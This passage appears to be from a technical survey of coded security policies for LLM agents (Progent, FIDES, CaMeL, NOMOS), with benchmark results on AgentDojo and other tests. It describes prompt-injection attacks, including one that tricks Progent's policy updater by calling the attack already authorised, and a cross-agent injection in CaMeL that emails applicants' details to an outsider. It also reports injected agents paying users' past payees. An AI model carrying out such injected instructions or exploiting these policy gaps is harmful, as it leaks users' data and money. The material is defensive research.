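Progent applies an update automatically only if the new rules permit nothing that the old ones block. Shi and colleagues call such an update a narrowing. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that a policy P allows, an update from P to P' is a narrowing when

```
A(P') ⊆ A(P)
```

Any other update is an expansion, which needs approval.

Progent checks policies with an SMT solver called Z3, because there are too many possible addresses to test calls one by one. An SMT solver takes a formula about numbers, strings and other values, and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist.

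Let Φ_P(v) be the formula stating that no forbid rule in P applies to a call with arguments v and at least one allow rule does. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that satisfy

```
Φ_P'(v) ∧ ¬Φ_P(v)
```

An update narrows a policy if there are no arguments, for any tool, that the new policy allows and the old one blocks.

Suppose the Project X assistant may write to anyone at the company except `partners@firm.example`, a mailing list that also reaches outside firms. The updater proposes a policy that misspells this address:

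```
P    forbid send_email  when { to == "partners@firm.example" }
     allow  send_email  when { to match "^[a-z]+@firm\.example$" }

P'   forbid send_email  when { to == "partner@firm.example" }
     allow  send_email  when { to match "^[a-z]+@firm\.example$" }
```

The new policy allows an address if it matches the pattern and is not `partner@firm.example`. The old policy blocks an address if it fails to match the pattern or is `partners@firm.example`. No address can both match the pattern and fail to match it, so `partners@firm.example` is the only address that the new policy allows and the old one blocks. The solver finds this address, and Progent asks for approval. A person comparing the two policies could easily overlook the missing "s".

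The new policy also blocks `partner@firm.example`, which the old one allowed, so neither policy is simply stricter than the other. Progent still counts the update as an expansion because it adds a permission. If the updater had instead kept the original forbid rule and replaced the pattern with the manager's address, the formula would have no solution and Progent would apply the update automatically.

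Repeating this check gives a guarantee for the whole session. Let P₀ be the first policy, or the most recent one that somebody approved. Each automatic update satisfies the condition above, so

```
A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ ...
```

A(P₀) therefore already contains every call the agent may make later. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. An injection that manipulates the updater can still remove permissions and make the task fail, but it cannot add permissions without approval.

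The protection this guarantee gives depends on the first policy, P₀. If the model that writes P₀ allows `send_email` to any address, A(P₀) already includes the outsider's address, so the agent can send the private message without any update for the solver to examine. A person reviews P₀ only if Progent is configured to require it. If Progent is set to approve every expansion, the guarantee still holds but provides no protection.

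### What Cedar's tools can prove

Cedar, the language used to write Amazon's refund rule, has tools for answering more general questions. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a program that translates Cedar policies into formulas for an SMT solver. The program compares an old set of policies with a new one and reports whether they are equivalent, whether the new set is more or less permissive, or whether each allows something the other does not.

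In AWS's example, a photo-sharing service lets people view a photo if they own it, or if it is a PNG or JPEG file and not private. A developer splits this policy into three simpler rules: one permits owners, one permits image files and one forbids access to private files. The program reports that the new rules are less permissive. Forbid rules take priority, so owners can no longer view their private photos. When the developer moves the privacy condition into the second permit rule, the program proves that the old and new policies are equivalent.

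The program can also check a single set of policies for rules that have no effect, such as a permit with contradictory conditions, a permit that another permit already covers, or a permit that a forbid rule always overrides. It can detect when the policies deny every request of a certain kind.

AWS has proved in Lean that the translation into formulas is correct. If the analysis confirms a property, the property holds for every possible request, and if it reports a violation, at least one real request causes it. Building such tools without proofs is risky, because the translation can contain subtle bugs. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes some that came to light only during the proofs. Torlak took one working day to verify five analyses used by an AWS service, though the proofs assume that the solver itself is correct. A demonstration tool, applied to eight example applications, took less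 than 20 milliseconds to generate each query and less than 40 to solve it. It found possible mistakes by the policy's author in three of the eight.

These tools need something to compare a rule with. If an administrator types 5000 instead of 500 in the refund rule, the rule is still consistent and still has an effect. Comparing it with an earlier version that had the right limit would expose the change, but no analysis of the rule alone can show which limit the company wanted.

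Similar methods can check an agent's whole plan before the agent carries it out. *Soteria* (2026) uses Dafny, an automated program verifier, to check that every call in a plan meets its tool's requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck and that every possible path through it complies with the policy.

### Turning a written policy into logic

Many organisations already have policies in ordinary prose, which somebody has to translate before a solver can use them. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) tries four ways of translating τ²-bench's 1,242-word airline policy.

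Winston and colleagues first asked a language model to write the formulas directly, which produced syntax errors and undefined symbols. When they returned the solver's error messages to the model, it wrote valid formulas but left out many essential rules. They then used an automated reasoning tool from AWS, which produced about 600 lines. A language model acting as judge estimated that these lines covered around 95% of the policy. Many of the rules were still too loose, so the researchers added their own instructions to the tool and corrected its output by hand.

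The rule about cancellations shows how a translation can look right and still be too loose. The tool expressed the right to cancel within 24 hours of booking as an implication:

```
booked_within_24h → can_cancel
```

A person would read the original policy as requiring some other justification for a later cancellation, but the formula doesn't require one. When `booked_within_24h` is false, the implication is true whatever the value of `can_cancel`, so the solver can set `can_cancel` to true and the engine permits the cancellation. A correct translation must also state that customers can cancel *only* on the grounds the policy lists.

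When the agent requests a tool call, a language model reads the conversation and fills in values such as the booking time. The Z3 solver then checks whether the call is compatible with the rules. It permits the call if at least one choice of the remaining unknown values satisfies them, so a missing rule or fact tends to let a call through, whereas a fail-safe default would block it. The language model can also misread the conversation and fill in the wrong values, and the solver cannot detect the error.

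Winston and colleagues ran the 50 airline tasks four times each, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. With the solver, the share of data-changing calls that were invalid fell from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct calls. The overall success rate rose slightly, and the agent became more consistent. The chance of completing a task in all four runs was 26% lower than the chance of completing it in a single run, compared with 40% lower without the solver. An invalid share of 29% is high for rules that a solver enforces exactly, which suggests that the translation, the filled-in values or both still contained errors. Some of the invalid calls may also have been mistakes that the policy does not cover.

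A proof that a checker matches its formal specification does not show that the specification captures the whole policy. In *interwhen* (2026), a model translates the policy into a formal specification in Lean, then writes a checker with a proof that it matches the specification. If the model left a rule out of the specification, the proof would still succeed. *MANTRA* (2026) describes a way to find some of these errors by comparing two formal descriptions of how an agent should behave. The Z3 solver searches for a sequence of tool calls on which they conflict, such as one that assigns a warehouse worker before checking the stock. A person can then work out which description is wrong, but the comparison misses any mistake that both descriptions share.

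### Finding rules that cannot work

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that looks for translation errors without a solver. A language model reads each clause of a written policy and links it to one or more tools and a condition, such as "the booking is in basic economy", from a fixed list. People write this list once for each kind of application, along with the code that evaluates each condition. The compiler repeats the linking step five times and keeps the rules that appear in most of the results.

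Ordinary code checks every proposed rule against the tools' names and arguments. In a shop's policy, the clause "authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation" became a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer. This included the two lookups that perform authentication, so no conversation could have continued. The compiler fixed the rule by exempting those two tools. It also corrected airline rules that required the customer's confirmation for read-only actions such as checking a flight's status, and dropped rules that depended on an argument the tool does not have.

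These checks repaired or rejected 29 of the 79 proposed rules for the airline and 7 of the 53 for the shop. After the compiler merged duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate experiment, 8 of the compiler's 14 airline rules and 3 of its 5 shop rules could never have worked. A larger model made some of the same errors, so a better translator would still have needed the checks.

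During a conversation, the policy engine takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages. An injection that makes the agent claim "the user has approved this transfer" therefore has no effect. If the engine lacks a fact that a rule requires, such as a confirmation, it blocks the call.

Yu and colleagues tested the rules on τ²-bench with a small open-weight model, Gemma 4 26B. They counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, because they could not use the compiled rules to find mistakes in those same rules. In the airline tasks, the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and the share of tasks completed in a single attempt rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. In the shop tasks, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9%, while completed tasks fell from 52.4% to 50.2%. Neither change in completed tasks was statistically significant, although the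 airline agent did significantly better at completing a task two, three or four times in a row. More than half of the remaining violations in the shop tasks were of two clauses that the compiler had missed.

AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote one page for each application and compiled it:

| Application | Attack success rate, no policy | Attack success rate, compiled rules | Tasks completed without an attack, no policy | Tasks completed without an attack, compiled rules |
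|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The Slack agent lost most of its usefulness because its tasks often involve people, channels or links that it finds while reading, and the rules allow only those the user named.

Five attacks succeeded in the travel application. Four only changed the agent's written answer, which rules about tool calls cannot prevent. In the fifth, the agent created a calendar event for the attacker. The written policy allowed only events whose title and participants the user had requested, but the compiled rule checked only whether the user had asked for some change. This user had asked the agent to send an email, so the rule allowed the event. The compiler's checks had passed the rule because it could work, even though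 it enforced less than the written policy required.

### Wrong labels and unclear requirements

A solver or compiler takes the intended property as given. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* that nobody can algorithmically define correctness or usefulness for a general-purpose AI system. People therefore have to judge whether a policy expresses what they want, and even a short clause can be hard to interpret.

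The airline policy requires explicit confirmation before the agent changes a booking. If the agent announces three changes and the customer replies "yes", that might confirm all three or only the first. Yu and colleagues' violation rate of 66.3% for the unguarded agent assumes that each change needs its own confirmation. The rate falls to 36.8% if one answer can cover them all. *PROBE* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in a simulated flight-booking service. Code could check 16 of its 20 policies exactly, but the other four, including explicit confirmation, needed a language model's judgment during training.

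Independent authors can also misread a policy in the same way. The NOMOS compiler turned "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocked every update to such a booking. The full policy lets these customers upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights, so the rule wrongly refused some upgrades. Yu and colleagues' hand-written rules contained the same mistake and agreed with all 228 refusals the compiled rules made in the recorded airline conversations. The error was found when a language model compared a sample of the refusals with the full policy. That model was also unreliable, getting the facts wrong in 30 of the 77 cases where it disagreed with the hand-written rules about possible violations.

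In the banking tests, the rules match the written policy, but the policy is too generous because it allows payments to anyone the user has paid before. In 8 of the 288 attacked runs, the agent responded to an injection by paying such a person, and the engine let the payment through. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and cost the user $41,250. The attack success rate excludes these payments because the money did not go to the attacker, even though the user had not asked for them.

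Policies that use labels also depend on the first label given to each piece of data. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed specifies well enough how to choose that label. If the user pastes the outsider's email into the request for a Project X summary, the agent's software labels the injection as trusted because it came from the user. The engine, though working correctly, would then apply the trusted-action policy to a false label and allow the agent to forward the private message.

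Developers can also forget to add a label. Microsoft's documentation for FIDES lists untrusted and public as the default for results from an unlabelled tool, but its May 2026 announcement listed trusted and public. Under the documented default, other unlabelled content still counts as trusted. Developers should check which default their version uses. Both are unsafe for secrets because they treat the tool's results as public. If a developer forgets to label a payroll tool, the confidentiality check will not stop the agent from posting salaries on a public page.

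### What ordinary tasks can reveal

Running an agent on ordinary tasks is a good way to find rules that are too strict, because those rules will block legitimate work. Microsoft's framework has a dry-run setting that tracks labels and records which calls the policy would have blocked, but lets every call run. A developer can read the record and correct the policy before turning enforcement on.

Yu and colleagues do something similar by replaying recorded conversations in which an unguarded agent completed its task. One telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler reversed this, producing a rule that blocked payment requests for overdue bills. The rule passed all the checks on tools and arguments, but in the replay it blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition caused no refusals when the compiler applied it to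 restoring a customer's phone line, so Yu and colleagues could remove it from the payment request tool alone. A replay can only test actions that appear in the recordings. One airline rule covered a tool that the agent had never used in a successful conversation, so the replay could not test it.

Ordinary tasks can expose a loose rule if the agent makes the mistake that the rule should have stopped. Winston and colleagues found some of their loose implications this way, by running the benchmark and looking at what the solver allowed. If the agent behaves well without an attacker, ordinary tasks won't expose the loose rule. Villa and colleagues therefore define completeness (behaving as expected when there is no attacker) separately from security against an attacker.

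An earlier set of NOMOS rules for the workspace application had high completeness but almost no security. Five of its six links between a rule and a tool depended on an argument called `recipient`, which those tools do not have, so those links never blocked anything. The agent completed 87.5% of ordinary tasks, the same as with no policy, but 7.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 7.3% with no policy. Yu and colleagues later added a check that compares each rule with its tool's arguments and replaces any condition that can never apply with a broader one. When they replayed the 41 runs in which an attack had succeeded through a tool call, the repaired rules blocked at least one of the attacker's calls in every run.

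## How many attacks do policies stop, and how much useful work do they block?

The best-known results for FIDES, Progent and CaMeL come from tests on the AgentDojo benchmark with models released in 2024 and 2025. All three systems stopped nearly every attack, but they differed in how much useful work the agent could still do. Newer models resist most of these attacks without a defence, so the results are now mainly of historical interest and researchers have had to look for harder tests.

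### The first results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues ran GPT-4o in an ordinary agent loop, in the same loop with labels and policy checks, and in FIDES, which also hides untrusted text in variables. They used one of AgentDojo's strongest attacks, in which the attacker knows which tools the agent has and tells the agent which ones to call. The unprotected agent carried out 152 injections. With policy checks, neither the ordinary agent nor FIDES carried out any.

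Hiding the text from the planner stops most attacks even without the checks. When Costa and colleagues turned the checks off, FIDES carried out 21 injections, because the planner could then open a variable and obey the text inside. A much simpler defence, in which a model chooses the tools for the task before the agent starts, let through 20 injections.

The protection was expensive. This table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack:

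| Application | Unprotected agent | Simple agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES's task completion rate was about 34 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's. Hiding the text accounted for about 24 of those points, which were lost even with the checks off. GPT-4o mixed up variable names and often failed to ask the quarantined model for the information it needed. The checks accounted for the other 11 or so.

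With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, hiding the text lowered task completion by only about 6 points, and FIDES completed 60.8% of tasks with checks on. The checks now lowered completion by about 17 points, probably because o1 got further with tasks that the policy then blocked. A better model can recover only the tasks that a weaker model failed through its own mistakes, not those the policy forbids.

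Attacks also disrupt the user's own task. With GPT-4o, the unprotected agent's average completion rate fell from 84.3% to 72.0% under attack, while FIDES's stayed at about 50%. This narrowed the gap between them from about 34 percentage points to about 22.

Shi and colleagues also used GPT-4o, and Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little change in the completion rate. That run approved every expansion of the policy automatically, so it measures how well GPT-4o chose the permissions and doesn't test Progent's guarantee that the agent gains no permissions without approval. When they instead refused every expansion, the guarantee applied, and the attack success rate was the lowest of their fully automatic settings.

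Progent also reduced successful attacks on models that already resisted most of them. The attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, and from 4.8% to 0.3% with Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections.

Narisetty and colleagues cite a test of CaMeL by its designers, who used OpenAI's o3 model. Under attack, the agent completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, and no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. This loss of 7 percentage points is much smaller than FIDES's, but the tests used different models, so they don't show which design is better.

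### What counts as a successful attack

AgentDojo's own scoring gave higher attack counts than the ones Costa and colleagues reported. They read through the successful attacks by hand and discarded three kinds of case:

- The benchmark sometimes counted an attack as soon as the agent requested a tool, even if the policy engine blocked the call. It did this for a Slack injection that asks the agent to invite someone to the workspace.
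- The policy sometimes allowed the attacker's action, such as creating a calendar event with no participants.
- Some injections changed only the agent's text, for example by making it recommend a place to visit.

The three corrections reduced the count from 160 to 152 for the unprotected agent, from 20 to 0 for the simple agent with checks, and from 3 to 0 for FIDES. The first correction is clearly right, since a blocked call does no damage. The other two are more debatable, because the attacker got what the injection asked for. The zeros therefore mean that no attack broke the policy, but a few may still have had an effect the user did not want.

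Shi and colleagues also corrected the Slack error by hand. They left out two travel injections that try to make the agent choose a particular hotel, arguing that an attacker who controls the hotel data could change the data instead. Their attack success rate and the results for FIDES therefore cover slightly different sets of attacks.

The wording of an injection matters even more. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven standard wordings on an undefended agent in AgentDojo. The agent carried out 2.1% of the attacks with the least effective wording and 45.1% with the most effective. A low attack success rate can therefore be due to a weak attack or a strong defence, and comparisons between papers are unreliable unless they used the same wording.

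Completion rates can be misleading too. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change their password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the planner the transactions' dates and amounts, which were trusted, but hid their descriptions, which an attacker could have written. The planner, GPT-4o, judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The policy allowed the change because the planner had read only trusted data.

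The benchmark counted this as a completed task, and the agent broke no rule. But the agent skipped the evidence it was supposed to examine. If the suspicious payment had been small and only its description had looked odd, the agent would have missed it by taking the same shortcut.

Costa and colleagues also found that a version of the agent that could never read untrusted text completed some tasks by luck. Asked for the price of a New Year's gift, it picked the only transaction dated 1 January. It passed another task, in which the right outcome was to do nothing, because it was unable to continue. With checks on, this agent completed about 46% of tasks on average, although by Costa and colleagues' classification it should have been able to complete only about 21%. When they replaced GPT-4o with o1, its score fell to 20%, perhaps because o1 guessed less. FIDES may also have completed some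 tasks with GPT-4o by guessing luckily.

### CaMeL on newer models

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in October 2026 with five models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They rebuilt AgentDojo for teams of agents, in which a coordinating agent passes parts of the user's request to specialists, such as an email agent and a calendar agent. Each agent runs its own copy of CaMeL. The researchers set no rules for individual tools, so they tested only the protection that comes from writing the program before reading any data.

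These are the attack success rates over 949 cases for each model:

| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

Hardly any of AgentDojo's attacks succeed against the best models even without a defence, so they no longer show much about how well a defence protects those models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapt have succeeded against every leading model in large tests.

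The few attacks that got past CaMeL all used a gap between the agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate it with a user who asks for a summary of some job applications to go to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The attack works like this:

1. The coordinating agent's planner writes its program without seeing the database.
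2. The program fetches the applications, has the quarantined model summarise them, and pastes the summary into a request to the messaging agent: "Send this summary to Julie via Slack".
3. The messaging agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner reads the injection.
4. That planner writes a program that sends the Slack message and also emails the details to the attacker.

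Each copy of CaMeL worked as designed, but the untrusted text lost its label when it passed from one agent to the next. A rule requiring a trusted recipient would not have stopped the email, because the second planner wrote the attacker's address into its own program, which CaMeL treats as trusted. A fixed list of permitted recipients would have blocked it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by giving each request separate fields for instructions and data. CaMeL's interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output, and passes the data on with its labels attached. After this change, no attack in the benchmark succeeded against any of the five models.

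Agents still complete fewer tasks with CaMeL, though the drop is smaller with better models. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks for teams of agents, the completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separating instructions from data lowered the rate by less than one further point with those two models. The researchers also had to describe the format of every tool's output, because CaMeL's planner writes the code that handles the output before seeing any.

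### Harder attacks and less favourable results

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) also found that older test cases had stopped working. None of the existing attacks in its sample succeeded against a recent model, with or without a defence. Newly generated attacks did better:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | – |
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptArmor | 7.5% | 90.0% |
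| DeBERTa classifier | 7.5% | 40.0% |

PromptArmor uses a language model to detect injections, and the DeBERTa classifier is a much smaller detector. The test was probably small, since all the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which would fit a set of 40 cases. CaMeL may therefore have stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor, and it completed less than a third as many tasks. Anyone facing only attacks like these would do better with PromptArmor, so the case for CaMeL depends on attackers who study the defence and adapt.

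The least favourable results come from agents that work through a command line. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested its own simplified versions of Progent's rules and CaMeL's checks on agents that run one shell command at a time. Each version was tested on 200 combinations of a task and an attack, with five models. Neither clearly reduced the attack success rate for any model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 6.5% to 27.1% under the simplified Progent rules.

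Part of the explanation may be how Nguyen and colleagues scored the attacks. A language model classified each session by whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. Under the matching instructions for human reviewers, partial and unsuccessful attempts counted as compliance. If an agent tries to upload a private key and the policy blocks the command, the session may therefore still count as a successful attack, even though the attacker gets nothing.

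Scoring by attempts favours defences inside the model, because they can keep the agent from trying the attacker's action, while a policy engine can only block the action once the agent has tried it. The rate was 7.8% for Meta-SecAlign-70B, for example, and 29.6% for the ordinary Llama model it was made from. A fair test of a policy has to check whether the attacker's action took effect.

The scoring does not explain the lost work. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the completion rate fell from 71.5% to 25.5% under the Progent rules and to 64.5% under the CaMeL checks. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusions to their own adaptations, which leave out most of CaMeL. Even so, a policy language that works well for separate, typed tools may need a lot of redesign to work for a shell.

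### Progent against an attacker who knows about it

All the tests so far used attacks that the researchers had fixed in advance. Narisetty and colleagues argue that such tests are a poor basis for confidence, because the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues later defeated had also looked strong in them. In June 2026, Narisetty's team retested Progent with an attack designed for it.

Their agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, which also wrote and updated Progent's policies. They took the first eight user tasks in three of AgentDojo's applications, paired each with every injected goal for that application, and ran the test three times. They left out the travel tasks, where the model got stuck in very long loops.

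The adapted injection targeted Progent's updater, which revises the policy during a task. The injection described the attacker's action as a harmless, necessary step that the user had already authorised. Progent ran with its default settings, which let the updater add permissions as well as remove them.

| Application | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, Progent | Adapted attacks, Progent | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, Progent |
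|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent cut the average attack success rate to about a sixth, and the adapted attack succeeded less often than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues call this weak evidence because they tested only one small model with one handwritten attack. The low rate may also reflect a poorly worded attack, since an injection gentle enough to seem harmless to the updater may seem less urgent to the agent, which then ignores it.

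Each Slack run also had only 40 cases, so the fall from 10.8% to 4.2% is a difference of fewer than three successful attacks per run. The zeros for the workspace tasks lower all three average attack success rates, which would be about 39%, 6% and 4% without those tasks.

The loss of useful work is larger and harder to attribute to chance. With Progent, the agent completed fewer than half as many Slack tasks under the standard attack, and about half as many workspace tasks. Shi and colleagues had found little loss with GPT-4o, so much of the difference may come from the small model's weaker policies.

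### Is a coded check harder to defeat than a detector?

An attacker can keep rewording an injection until a detector misses it, but in the Project X case no wording can make the outsider's address match the manager's. The attacker would instead have to find a flaw in the policy, get the data mislabelled, find an action the engine does not check, or do the damage through actions the policy allows.

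*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that checks in ordinary code are more reliable than defences that depend on the model to protect itself. The researchers hid secrets in a model's instructions and built an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. They tested nine defences with more than 20,000 attacks, and every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. When ordinary code checked each reply before the user saw it, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks.

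That check was easier to write than most policies for agents, because the researchers knew in advance which secrets must not appear. The right rule for an agent is often less clear, for example when the agent must pay a supplier whose account number appears only in an email. The experiment supports enforcing clear rules in code, but it provides little evidence about whether someone can write a clear rule for a given task.

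Tests with fixed attacks are not enough to judge how well coded policies work, because a checker that uses a language model can also do well on them. In AgentVisor, a language model compares each tool call with the user's request without seeing the untrusted text. Ying and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.65% and an average loss of 1.45% in completed tasks. These figures resemble the best results for coded policies, but the tests used only standard handwritten attacks, not attacks optimised against the checker.

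Some adaptive tests of policies exist. Shi and colleagues attacked Progent's updater in three ways, and Narisetty and colleagues put the attack success rates at roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. Ma and colleagues' automated attacker also had little success against ROPE, which checks where each value came from. But the designers of both systems ran these tests themselves. Peters-Gill and colleagues broke CaMeL with a new attack that exploited a place where the system stopped tracking the data, without making any of its checks give a wrong answer.

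Another approach, which Tiffany and colleagues used for Sapien, is to assume the attacker completely controls the agent and check what the policy would allow. If the engine works correctly, rewording an injection cannot change the result. The method is therefore more informative about a policy than a low attack success rate from a fixed test, but it depends on a good list of attackers' goals.

Several attacks on coded policies still need independent tests. Narisetty and colleagues did not test injections optimised using the model's weights, or attacks that use only permitted tools. They also propose testing whether attackers can forge the source of data, trick users into giving approval, or learn secrets from an agent's behaviour. Attacks through permitted tools matter most for a correctly written policy, because a better engine cannot block an action that the policy allows.

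### Computing costs

CaMeL uses almost three times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, as an agent without a defence. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. A defence in which a model cleans each tool result before the agent reads it produced nearly as much output, but needed only 0.51 times the input.

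In Narisetty and colleagues' retest, Progent made about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model wrote the first policy and then checked whether to update it after each tool call. This figure is not directly comparable with CaMeL's, since a call that updates a policy may be much shorter than one that plans a task. FIDES also makes extra calls whenever its planner queries the quarantined model. Costa and colleagues had not tried to make FIDES efficient, and suggest sending several queries at once and running several tool calls in parallel.

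Checking the rules takes very little time, as FORGE's tests showed. Most of the computation comes from running the models that write the policies or read the hidden text, so an organisation that can protect its agent with a few fixed, handwritten rules avoids nearly all of it.

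## Which tasks and applications can such policies cover?

How much of an agent's work a policy can cover depends mainly on when the agent learns which steps to take. If the user's request determines the steps, someone can write the rules before the agent reads anything an attacker may have written. If the steps depend on an email or a web page, strict rules will block some legitimate work and loose ones will leave room for an attack.

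### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Costa and colleagues define this difference formally. A task has a request, a list of tools and a set D of possible starting data, such as every mailbox the user might have. For each possible mailbox d, let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete the task, where a sequence consists of tool calls and a final answer. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for every d in D:

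```
⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅      (intersection over all d in D)
```

If no single sequence works for all of them, the task is data-dependent.

Sending the three latest emails to a colleague on Slack is data-independent, because the agent fetches the emails, stores them in a variable and sends the variable, whatever the emails contain. Summarising the emails first is a middle case, because the planner still requests the same calls every time but a quarantined model has to read the emails and write the summary. The Project X task is also a middle case.

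Booking a hotel only if its rating is above 4 is a data-dependent task, because the rating determines whether the correct sequence of actions includes a booking. The planner therefore needs the rating before it can choose the next step.

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 tasks by hand:

| Application | Data-independent | Data-independent, with a quarantined model | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
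| Workspace | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 0.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

About a fifth of all the tasks are data-dependent. With a perfect model, FIDES should be able to complete the rest under Costa and colleagues' policies, because its planner never has to read untrusted text for those.

That estimate is generous because their policies for consequential tools check only who influenced the decision to call a tool, not where its arguments came from. Paying a bill from a file counts as data-independent because it takes the same steps whatever the bill contains, but such a policy would still let an injection in the file change the account number.

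Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, use a classification that sets such tasks apart:

- In a fully specified task, the request names the action and all its details, as in "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street, Springfield, IL 62701."
- In a parameter-open task, the request names the action, but the agent has to look up a detail such as the amount or the recipient. Paying the bill is an example.
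- In an action-open task, the request leaves the action itself to outside content, as in "Please do all the tasks I have on my TODO list" followed by a web address.

With GPT-4o-mini as the agent and no defence, 87.5% of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded on action-open tasks, compared with at most 63.9% in either of the other two task groups. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the attack success rate at or below 11% in every group. Ma and colleagues explain that on many action-open tasks, Progent and DRIFT permit only tools that read data. This prevents an injection from causing a payment, but it also prevents the agent from making a payment that the user's to-do list calls for.

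### Why "read this file and follow it" fails

In many of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent must read a file and carry out the instructions in it. Costa and colleagues found that these tasks accounted for many of FIDES's failures. Once the planner has read the file, the conversation is untrusted, and the policy blocks the planner from scheduling a payment or updating the user's details.

The restricted answers that help with the hotel booking are little use here. A yes or no is enough to decide whether to book, but a file of instructions could ask for almost anything, so the planner has to read free text. The owner's instructions and an attacker's then reach the planner in the same form and with the same label, so a policy based on labels must allow both or block both.

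A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by listing the possible actions in advance. Costa and colleagues suggest letting the quarantined model choose among scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding an email. An attacker can make the model choose wrongly but cannot add a fourth option. This works for an assistant with a few routine jobs, but not for one that has to follow whatever instructions a file contains. Sapien handles such requests by treating the file as though the user had typed it, which is safe only if nobody else can edit the file.

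Some of FIDES's failures were avoidable. In one Slack task, the user named the channel, but the planner requested a list of all channels anyway. The channel names were untrusted, so this call restricted everything that followed. Costa and colleagues suggest giving planners information about the labels and policies, so that they can choose steps that the policies allow.

Narisetty and colleagues say the deepest open problem in this area is tasks in which untrusted text must lead to a consequential action. They say nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks can be made secure. The usual answer is to ask the user to endorse the action.

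### Agents built to do less

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the agent instead of the policy. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that achieve this to different degrees by limiting what the agent can do:

| Pattern | What the agent can do | What it cannot do | What an attacker can still influence |
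|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Choose from a fixed list of actions, or fill in a template | See the results of its actions | The choice of action, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan-then-execute | Read results while following a fixed list of calls | Add or replace a call | The arguments of the planned calls |
| Map-reduce | Have a separate model examine each document | Pass free text from a document to a model with tools | The answer about the attacker's own document |
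| Dual LLM | Move untrusted text between tools in variables | Let the planner read the text | The contents of the variables |
| Code-then-execute | Write a program with calls to tools and quarantined models | Rewrite the program after reading data | The values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Turn a message into a query, then delete the message | Refer back to the message when it answers | The query, and any data the query returns |

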